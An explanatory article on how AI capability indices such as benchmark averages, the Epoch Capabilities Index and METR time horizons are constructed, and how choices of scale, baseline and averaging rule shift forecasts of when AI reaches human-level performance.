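# How the construction of AI capability indices changes forecasts of when AI surpasses humans

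## How a test score becomes a forecast date

A capability index is a single number that represents how capable an AI system is. Researchers calculate it from many test results, or from a proxy such as the amount of computing used in training. They plot the number against the release dates of successive systems, draw a trend through the best systems and extend it into the future. The forecast date is when the trend reaches a chosen level, such as the performance of human experts. Forecasters use these dates to estimate when AI will surpass people at some kind of work. Some laws and company safety policies also impose duties at certain levels of capability, and people can use the same trends to predict when systems will reach those levels.

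Anyone who builds an index must choose which tests to include, how to combine them and which people to compare the systems with. Because these choices differ, two careful groups assessing the same systems in the same month can forecast dates a year or more apart.

### Why a single benchmark runs out

Most indices are built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. One of the best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam released in 2020 that covers subjects from history to genetics. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) traces its scores in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3, the best language model of 2020, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions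 contain errors, so no system can get much past 93% without cheating, and AI companies have stopped reporting the score.

A straight line through the 2020 and 2023 results rises about 14 points a year and reaches a perfect score in 2024. A line through the 2023 and 2025 results rises about two points a year. The gains shrank because the exam had few questions left that the best systems still got wrong, not because AI progress slowed sevenfold.

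A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical error expected in that gap. The index is close to 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions where the best system scores 91% and the fifth-best 89%, the index is about 0.8, which they class as high saturation.

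By this measure, Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they examined were highly saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. This count depends on a setting in the formula, which treats 10,000 questions as if they were 100 to keep very large benchmarks from looking too precise. If it counted all 10,000, the index in the example would fall to almost zero. They report that counting every question barely changes the ranking of benchmarks but leaves only 18.3% of them in the same one of five saturation bands, so the ranking is less sensitive to this setting than the count is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years, much less than the period many forecasts cover.

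Benchmarks also measure poorly at the bottom of their range. In Epoch AI's data, the GPT-4 of March 2023 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% of a set of mock competition problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 91% of the competition set at its high setting and 27% of FrontierMath, an even harder set. Neither the school set nor the competition set alone could have measured the gap between the two systems, because GPT-4 was already near the top of the first and near the bottom of the second.

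Index builders want a measure that stays useful after any one test becomes outdated, and they use several methods. Some indices take a weighted average of scores on many benchmarks. Others, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimate each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a common scale, so that systems can be compared even if they took different tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take skilled people. It then gives each system a time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Other measures don't test skills and instead track training compute or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text.

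### From a number to a date

With any of these rulers, the step from number to date is a single division:

date = today + (target − current level) ÷ rate of improvement

The current level is normally that of the frontier, the best systems available at a given date. The formula assumes that the rate holds until the target, so it needs a scale on which progress has been roughly steady. For time horizons, that means counting in doublings. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an exponential curve fitted the systems released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target horizon to the current one. Multiplying that number by the doubling time in months gives the wait in months.

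In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest horizon of a public system at 27 hours and the doubling time at 3.6 months. If the target is a working month of 167 hours (one twelfth of a 2,000-hour year), the horizon must grow by a factor of 6.2, or 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take about nine and a half months, until early September 2027. At METR's earlier estimate of seven months per doubling (*METR Time Horizons*), it would take a little over 18 months, until around the start of June 2028.

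Changing the starting level or the target gives the other rows below.

| Current horizon | Target | Doublings | Months at a 3.6-month doubling time | Months at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | Working month, 167 hours | 2.6 | 9.5 | 18.4 |
| 62 hours (2.3 times higher) | Working month, 167 hours | 1.4 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| 12 hours (2.3 times lower) | Working month, 167 hours | 3.8 | 13.8 | 26.8 |
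| 27 hours | Working week, 40 hours | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 27 hours | Working year, 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22.4 | 43.5 |

An error in the level or the target shifts the forecast date by a fixed number of months, however distant the target is. An error in the rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally, so it matters more for distant targets. The two doubling times give nearly the same date for a target of one working week, but dates 21 months apart for one working year.

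### Where the rate comes from

A doubling time depends on the period used to estimate it. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), estimated the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. In the working-month example, those doubling times give waits of just under 12 months, 16 months and 18 months.

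The set of tasks also matters. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its suite and dropped flawed ones, and its estimates of the rate of progress rose markedly. *METR Time Horizons* put the new rate at tenfold growth a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with roughly threefold growth a year before 2024. Part of the difference between the doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months may therefore come from the change in tasks. METR (2026) concluded that it needed to define more carefully the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. *METR Time Horizons* also expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November 2026 figure shows no slowdown yet.

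### How firm the level is

METR treats the time a person needs for each task as a known quantity, although it often rests on a few attempts and sometimes on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 62-hour and 12-hour rows of the table come from applying that factor to the November figure, on the assumption that it holds there too. This moves the forecast date by 4.3 months at the faster doubling time and 8.4 months at the slower one. A 10% error in the doubling time would change the nine-and-a-half-month wait by only one month, so in this example the date depends more on the uncertainty in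 the horizon than on the uncertainty in the doubling time.

Levels are least certain for the newest systems, because few tasks are hard enough for them to fail. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the faster rate and more than two years at the slower. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to about eight or 20. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

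Which system leads can depend on the index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On a version of the index restricted to software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The leading system may also be missing from the data. METR cautions that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models. A forecast that starts from the best measured system starts too low if a better one exists.

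In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, used this arithmetic to forecast the horizon at the end of the year. She started from about five hours and a pace of slightly under two doublings a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her January median. But METR measured it on different tasks, so it does not clearly show whether her January or March view was more accurate.

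Timothy Lee's April 2026 projection shows how quickly new inputs change a forecast date. Assuming that the length of tasks AI systems can manage doubles every six or seven months, he expected them to manage week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks, which he counted as 160 hours, in 2028. With the November level and doubling rate, the date for month-long tasks moves up to late summer 2027.

### Which people, and which line

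A parity date is the date on which a projected trend reaches a human baseline, which is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The date depends on which group is chosen. Most adults cannot do cybersecurity tasks at all, so an AI system reaches parity with the average person almost as soon as it can do any of them. Parity with a specialist comes later, and parity with a team of specialists later still, because team members can pool their knowledge and divide the work. Akhtar and colleagues point out that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. They also distinguish human-level performance from saturation, because systems that have all passed the human score can still score differently on a benchmark.

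METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years of relevant experience on average but no background knowledge of the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an established employee's work. If, for illustration, an employee who knows the project works three times as fast as a newcomer, a month of that employee's work is about 500 hours on METR's scale. The date in the example then becomes later by nearly six months at the faster doubling time or 11 months at the slower.

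A team is even harder to place on this scale. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. A long horizon therefore describes long, connected work that one person would carry through, and measuring whether AI matches a team requires a separate baseline.

Leading an index does not show that a system matches any of these groups. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

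A threshold date is the date on which a projected trend reaches a level that a law or safety policy treats as dangerous or as a trigger. That level need not refer to human performance. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for the speed of AI progress. The company would meet it if overall progress in capabilities ran twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the automation of research was a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's investigation of the company that it had already done so. On Cotra's reading, the threshold date came before the date of parity with Epoch AI's employee standard, which the leading systems had not yet met when Hong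 tested them that November.

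## Why the choice of scale changes a projection

The formula for a forecast date divides the distance to a target by the rate of improvement. Both are differences between numbers on an index, so the formula is valid only if a ten-point gap represents the same difference in capability anywhere on the index. Test scores can rank systems correctly even when this condition fails.

### Ordinal and interval scales

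An ordinal scale records only order. A leaderboard ranking, for example, shows that the top system is better than the runner-up, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences between the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, the gap from 10° to 20° equals the gap from 20° to 30°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10°, because the zero is a convention. Ratio scales, such as those for length and mass, also have a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

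Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, distinguishes these scales by which changes to the numbers they allow. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order. An interval scale allows only multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each. A statement about the numbers is meaningful if it stays true under every allowed change.

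A straight-line forecast on an interval scale passes this test. Doubling every score and the target doubles both the distance to the target and the rate of progress, so the forecast date doesn't change. Epoch AI could therefore set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI without changing any such forecast.

Forecasts fail on an ordinal scale because it fixes only the ranking of systems, and rescaling the scores can change the forecast date without changing the ranking. Suppose the best systems of three successive years score 10, 20 and 30, and the target is 60. A straight line through these scores reaches the target three years after the last score. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, an accelerating trend, and a line from the first to the last reaches the squared target of 3,600 after six years and nine months. Taking logarithms of the original scores gives a slowing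 trend, and a line from the first to the last reaches the target after about 15 months.

Chess players and chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The linear trend in papers that call chess progress merely linear is thus a property of the rating formula. Ord also shows that taking logarithms can turn faster-than-exponential growth into slower growth, so a forecast of faster-than-exponential growth is always a claim about a particular scale.

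### A worked example with logits

Percentages have a floor and a ceiling, and analysts often stretch them out with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of about 1, 88% about 2 and 95% about 2.9. Scores below 50% have the corresponding negative logits, so 27% is about −1. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, which raises a score of 50% by 23 percentage points but a score of 5% by only about seven.

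The table assumes a human baseline of 95% and a system that gains exactly one logit a year. It shows how long after the last of three yearly scores a forecaster would expect the system to reach the baseline if they extended a straight line through the first and last scores.

| Yearly scores | Wait on raw scores | Wait on logits |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 12%, 27% | 6.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 50%, 73%, 88% | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |

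For the low-scoring system, the raw line puts parity more than two years too late because it averages in the slow gains near the floor. For the high-scoring system, it puts parity about seven months too early because it extends the fast gains of the middle range into the region where gains shrink. With this baseline and three yearly scores, the two methods agree when the latest score is about 41%. A forecaster therefore cannot tell whether a date projected from raw benchmark scores is too early or too late without knowing where the system sat on the curve.

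A straight line through the logits is correct here because the example assumes steady gains in logits, but a real system might gain steadily on some other scale. A straight line through the odds would put the low-scoring system's parity date 117 years away. That line would fit poorly, since the odds visibly grow by a constant factor. An exponential curve through the odds gives the same date as a straight line through the logits. Choosing a scale and choosing a curve are both ways of assuming what will stay constant.

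### When a scale has equal intervals

Item response theory (IRT) provides a reason to use logits beyond convenience. IRT is a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the logit of a system's chance of success equals its ability minus the question's difficulty. The difficulty cancels when two systems face the same question, so a one-logit lead multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every question. This gives the unit a fixed meaning.

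Stanford AIMS Lab explains how to check whether real results have this structure. Suppose system A does at least as well on question 2 as system B does on question 1, and B does at least as well on question 3 as system C does on question 2. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, A must do at least as well on question 3 as C does on question 1. If A does worse, no set of abilities and difficulties can reproduce the results. Researchers can run this check on AI systems by putting each question to a system hundreds of times and estimating its probability of success directly. They can rarely run it on people, because people remember a question once they have seen it.

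Many indices, including the ECI, use a more flexible model in which each benchmark also has its own discrimination, which is how sharply its scores separate weaker systems from stronger ones. One unit of ability is then worth more logits on some benchmarks than on others. The ranking stays consistent, but which intervals count as equal now depends on the curve the analyst assumed. This helps explain why papers disagree about whether such scores form an interval scale. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an IRT capability score as its example of an interval scale, while *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites psychometricians who hold that any order-preserving transformation of the fitted abilities gives an equally valid model.

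Even a scale that passes the check may measure the wrong thing. If systems have memorised a coding benchmark to different degrees, equal differences in their scores can reflect equal differences in memorisation rather than in coding ability.

### Lewis's argument against any general axis

The broadest criticism of capability trends is Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Lewis argues that a score describes capability only if it tracks whatever the test measures, and whatever the test measures tracks what people care about. Scores can rank capability correctly even if both relationships are loose, but the relationships must be almost exact for gaps in scores to show the sizes of gaps in capability. For example, someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would call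 them 50% better.

Even a measurement in physical units need not be proportional to the ability it is used to track. Sprint times are on a ratio scale and faster runners tend to be better footballers, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Lewis puts pretraining loss in the same category as human reaction time, which correlates with intelligence but is not proportional to it.

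His examples show how much the measures differ on the size of a single step. The paper that introduced the ECI's method put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Measured in minutes of time horizon, the later gap was about 30 times the earlier one. Yet many people found the later step less impressive. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. To explain the mismatch with public impressions, the paper suggested that either the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change feel gradual or thin data had distorted the estimates for older systems. Lewis thinks the modelling assumptions produced the intervals from the start.

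Time horizons are the most awkward case for him. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours was more than double the 4.9 hours of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single release would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so a steady gain in ability appears as exponential growth in the horizon. On METR's tasks, a system's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of the suite it solves. Epoch AI likewise found, when it launched the ECI, that a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling. The nearly straight ECI chart and the steep time-horizon chart therefore show almost the same trend on different scales.

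### Two indices, possibly one artefact

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. At the faster ECI pace, a target that was ten years away at the old pace would be reached in a little over five.

Lewis doubts that agreement between the two measures strengthens the case for a real change, as it normally would, because the kind of tests behind both may have changed at the same stage of AI progress. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, arrived in 2024 along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the ECI data, he found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the average discrimination of earlier ones. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with much longer ones,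 and its trend steepens at about the point where systems move from the short tasks to the long ones.

Longer tasks magnify small improvements. If a system's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task of 20 independent steps rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration as systems reach the longer tasks, unless the statistical model fully accounts for this effect.

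Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but none in WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. This result fits Lewis's account, since WeirdML is a single benchmark with lower discrimination and no join between old and new tests. Epoch AI gives two other possible explanations. Companies had not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions, and only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

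Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may distinguish better between AI systems, and the index's statistical model may be correctly accounting for this, in which case the acceleration is real. He did not refit the index on older or newer benchmarks alone, because discarding so much data could hide a genuine change. The original finding also calls for caution. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its own method for detecting accelerations as fairly ad hoc, with a high rate of false alarms on synthetic data. For now, the two accelerations are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

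An artefact of this kind would not necessarily make a forecast date wrong. If the target lies in the part of the scale covered by the sharper tests, the distance to the target and the rate of progress are both inflated, and the errors cancel. The date is wrong when the trend crosses from one kind of test to another before it reaches the target.

### The reply from prediction

A forecaster can answer that a projection doesn't require a true unit of capability, only a scale on which the trend is steady and the target's position is known. The designers of chess ratings, for example, used evidence from results to settle their choice of scale. They originally assumed normally distributed performances, but later switched to a logistic curve because weaker players were winning more often than the normal curve predicted.

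A past trend may look straight only because it covers a short period. A system that gains one logit a year and scores 27%, 50% and 73% follows a straight line in raw percentages. Extending that line puts the system at the 95% baseline in just under a year, when it will actually take almost two. Forecasters often cannot detect this mistake in advance from benchmark data. When Epoch AI's researchers compared a logistic curve with a straight line clipped at the floor and ceiling, the two fitted the ECI's data about equally well. Those curves differ most near the ends, where a 95% baseline lies. Epoch AI ranked its candidate trends mainly by how well they predicted scores over the next six months, and several accelerating curves did well enough that it could not pin down a growth rate. A six-month test gives little help in choosing between curves that diverge over five years.

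### The reply from outside units

Another way to fix the intervals is to tie scores to something with its own units, as economists have tried with school tests. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, rescaled American children's reading scores without changing their order. On some scales, the gap between black and white pupils did not grow from kindergarten to third grade, and on others it grew twice as much as on the published scale. In *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2018), they replaced each score with the average years of education that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, race played no part in how the gap changed over the first eight years of school.

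Years of education are equal units only for questions about education, and a scale based on later income could space the same scores differently. For AI, Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* rejects trend lines through ordinary benchmark scores but is more accepting of measures with natural units, such as time horizons, the time people save by using AI, or the profits an AI agent earns. METR's use of human working time is the best-known attempt to measure AI in natural units. The unit is clear, but equal multiples of it need not be equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

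Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad option because people already know why they care about unemployment or revenue. One reader of his essay replied that Anthropic's revenue, on its current trend, would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. Using a familiar unit makes it clear what is being forecast, but doesn't ensure that the trend will continue.

### Which objections survive

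The replies work best for narrow questions. If the target is a 95% score on a stated set of tasks, the forecaster needs a scale that predicts scores well, and it does not matter whether that scale also measures intelligence. Lewis's objection still applies fully to claims about AI in general, such as that it is halfway to human level or that one release was twice as large an advance as another. It also applies to claims of acceleration that hold on one reasonable scale but not on another.

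Neither reply rules out the shared artefact he describes. Although human time is an external unit, the slope of METR's trend could still change where the tasks shift from short to long, and a trend distorted in this way can predict well for months. Settling the question would require results from tests that separate stronger models from weaker ones equally sharply across the whole period.

He also objects that when a forecaster extends a trend to a chosen level, the hardest part is choosing the level. Neither reply solves this problem, because a forecaster can use a trend to estimate when AI systems will reach a 167-hour horizon without knowing what such a system could do in a job.

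## Weighted averages of benchmark scores

The simplest capability index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Its builder chooses the benchmarks, puts their scores on a common scale, decides how much each one counts and adds up the results. Each of these steps can change a system's score by several points.

### How the Artificial Analysis index is built

The best-known current example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI systems. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories.

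| Category | Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects that span several weeks | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 10% |
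| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalling facts (10%) and not making them up (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 hard questions, half reasoning and half knowledge | 10% |

Most of these scores are already percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which has no upper limit. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, whose rating is fixed at 1,000, therefore scores 25%. A lead of 100 Elo points adds five percentage points to the benchmark score and 0.75 points to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points to the index, the same effect as doubling the benchmark's weight.

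The spread of scores on a benchmark also affects how much it influences the index. If the leading systems all score between 90% and 92% on a benchmark with a 10% weight, it can separate them by only 0.2 index points. If they range from 20% to 60%, it can separate them by four points. A saturated benchmark therefore has almost no influence on the ranking, whatever its weight.

Scoring rules also affect benchmark scores. AutomationBench-AA scores a task as zero if the system breaks a prohibition, however much of the work it completes, and GDP.pdf gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. Partial credit would raise the scores without any change in the systems.

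The weights are a judgement about what matters. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, weighting each capability by how often it appears in that field's real tasks. AA-Briefcase counts for 30% of the finance and accounting index, twice its share of the main one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores.

A score of 100 on the main index would require full marks on eight benchmarks and an AA-Briefcase rating of at least 2,500, which is not the same as human-level performance.

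### What a new version does to old scores

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the index in 2026, partly because benchmarks kept saturating. In January, the top score fell from 73 on the previous version to 50 on version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In June, version 4.1 dropped a saturated test of instruction-following, replaced several benchmarks with harder editions and gave more weight to tasks in which systems act as agents. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' April 2026 *Recent open weights model launches* and its June 2026 announcement.

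| System | Version 4.0 (April) | Version 4.1 (June) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | −8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro went from last of these five to third without any reported change to the system. The October change lowered some systems' scores more. Artificial Analysis gave NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL a score of 26 in mid-October and 14 on its November list. Smaller updates have much less effect. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade answers in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

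A chart that joined the top published scores would show 73 in late 2025, 50 in January, 60 in April and 58 in October, making it look as if the best systems had become worse. When statisticians revise a price index, they can link the old basket to the new one using a period with prices for both. Scores could similarly be converted using systems tested on both versions of the index, but the correction would be five points based on GPT-5.5 and 12 based on MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

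That disagreement changes forecast dates. On version 4.0, the top score among closed systems rose from 35 to 60 in about a year. If a forecaster switched to version 4.1 but kept that rate and the same target score, the forecast date would move back by 2.4 months starting from GPT-5.5's score, and by nearly six months starting from MiMo-V2.5-Pro's.

Retesting every old system on each new set of benchmarks would solve the problem, but it is expensive and some systems are no longer available. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of language-model designs, found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of its entries. On 2 November, six days after version 5.0 came out, only 15 entries had an overall score on that version. He records the date and version with every score, and warns that a difference between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as differences between the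 systems.

Weighted averages are best suited to comparing systems on the same set of benchmarks at one time. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Gemini 4 Argon 50 on version 5.0 of its index. Averages cannot show a long-term trend when the set of benchmarks keeps changing. To track trends, the company launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0 that puts systems from different years on one continuous scale.

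### Ten abilities with equal weight

Other averages are based on a theory of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of ability tests. Each ability contributes up to ten percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

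| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Almost all of the 30-point gain came from five abilities, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They specify abilities rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can replace saturated tests with better ones, but two evaluators may also give the same system different scores.

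*A Definition of AGI* warns that its total score, an equally weighted average of ten ability scores, can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be unable to retain anything it learned on the job. The paper therefore recommends publishing all ten scores with the total.

### When strengths hide a weakness

An arithmetic mean lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. Two common alternatives limit this. The geometric mean multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum uses only the lowest score.

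Suppose a system scores 80, 60 and 4 on tests of three abilities, and people score 70 on each. Each of the system's scores rises by ten points a year until it reaches 100.

| Method | Score today | Score in one year | Wait until the score reaches 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 48 | 58 | 2.3 years |
| Geometric mean | 27 | 45 | 3.3 years |
| Minimum | 4 | 14 | 6.6 years |

The choice of average moves the date of parity by more than four years, although the system and its progress are the same in every row. When the arithmetic mean reaches 70, the system scores 100 and 83 on its two stronger abilities but 27 on the third. That may count as parity in work where people can easily cover for the weak ability, but the same weakness could rule the system out of a job that needs all three.

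Extrapolating the geometric mean without seeing the scores for each ability can also produce a wrong forecast. The mean rises from 27 to 45 in the first year because the weakest ability more than triples. A straight line through those two values reaches 70 after 2.4 years, almost a year too early.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this idea to the ten abilities through a family of generalised means:

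M(p) = (average of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at p = −1, which weak scores pull down even more. Fourati averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 24%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 58% (the scores Fourati used total one point more than those in the table). GPT-4 gets 7%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 27%.

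The averaging rule alone can move a projected date by seven years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through their totals of 27% and 57% reaches 100% around the start of 2029, while a line through Fourati's totals of 7% and 24% reaches it in mid-2036. Two systems are far too few to establish a trend, but they are enough to show this effect.

The later date is not necessarily the safer forecast. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that matches GPT-5 except that its memory-storage score rises from 0% to 30%. The arithmetic mean rises only from 58% to 61%, but the score under Fourati's formula rises from 24% to about 55%, closing about two-fifths of the remaining gap to 100%. Extrapolating a straight line cannot predict such a jump, so a forecaster who cares about bottlenecks would do better to project the weakest abilities separately.

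Scores of exactly zero also require an arbitrary choice. GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero because it scores zero on memory storage. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks and reports 16%. Replacing them with one thousandth would give 31%. The combined measure is less sensitive to the replacement value because it averages over many values of p.

The result also depends on how finely the index divides abilities. GPT-5's 40% for visual processing is an average of four parts, two of which are zero. When Fourati took a weighted geometric mean of the parts of each ability, visual processing fell to about 1%, and on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19%. Narrower categories will usually contain more zeros, which lower the score under a strict average such as the geometric mean.

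Fourati argues that the lower totals are more realistic because they are closer to scores on hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support because both benchmarks are deliberately difficult, and scores on an easier test of the same skills would have been closer to the arithmetic mean.

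Neither measure has a published score for the leading systems of late 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4, running in software that lets it act as an agent, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, since some abilities are hard to test.

The averaging rule matters much less when no score is close to zero. In Raschka's gallery, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 26 and the geometric mean is 24, although the minimum is 13.

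### Averages of ranks and win rates

Benchmarks use different units, but systems can be ranked on each benchmark and their ranks averaged without converting the scores. A similar method averages each system's win rate, which is the share of other systems it beats on a benchmark. Under both methods, a system's result depends on which other systems are included.

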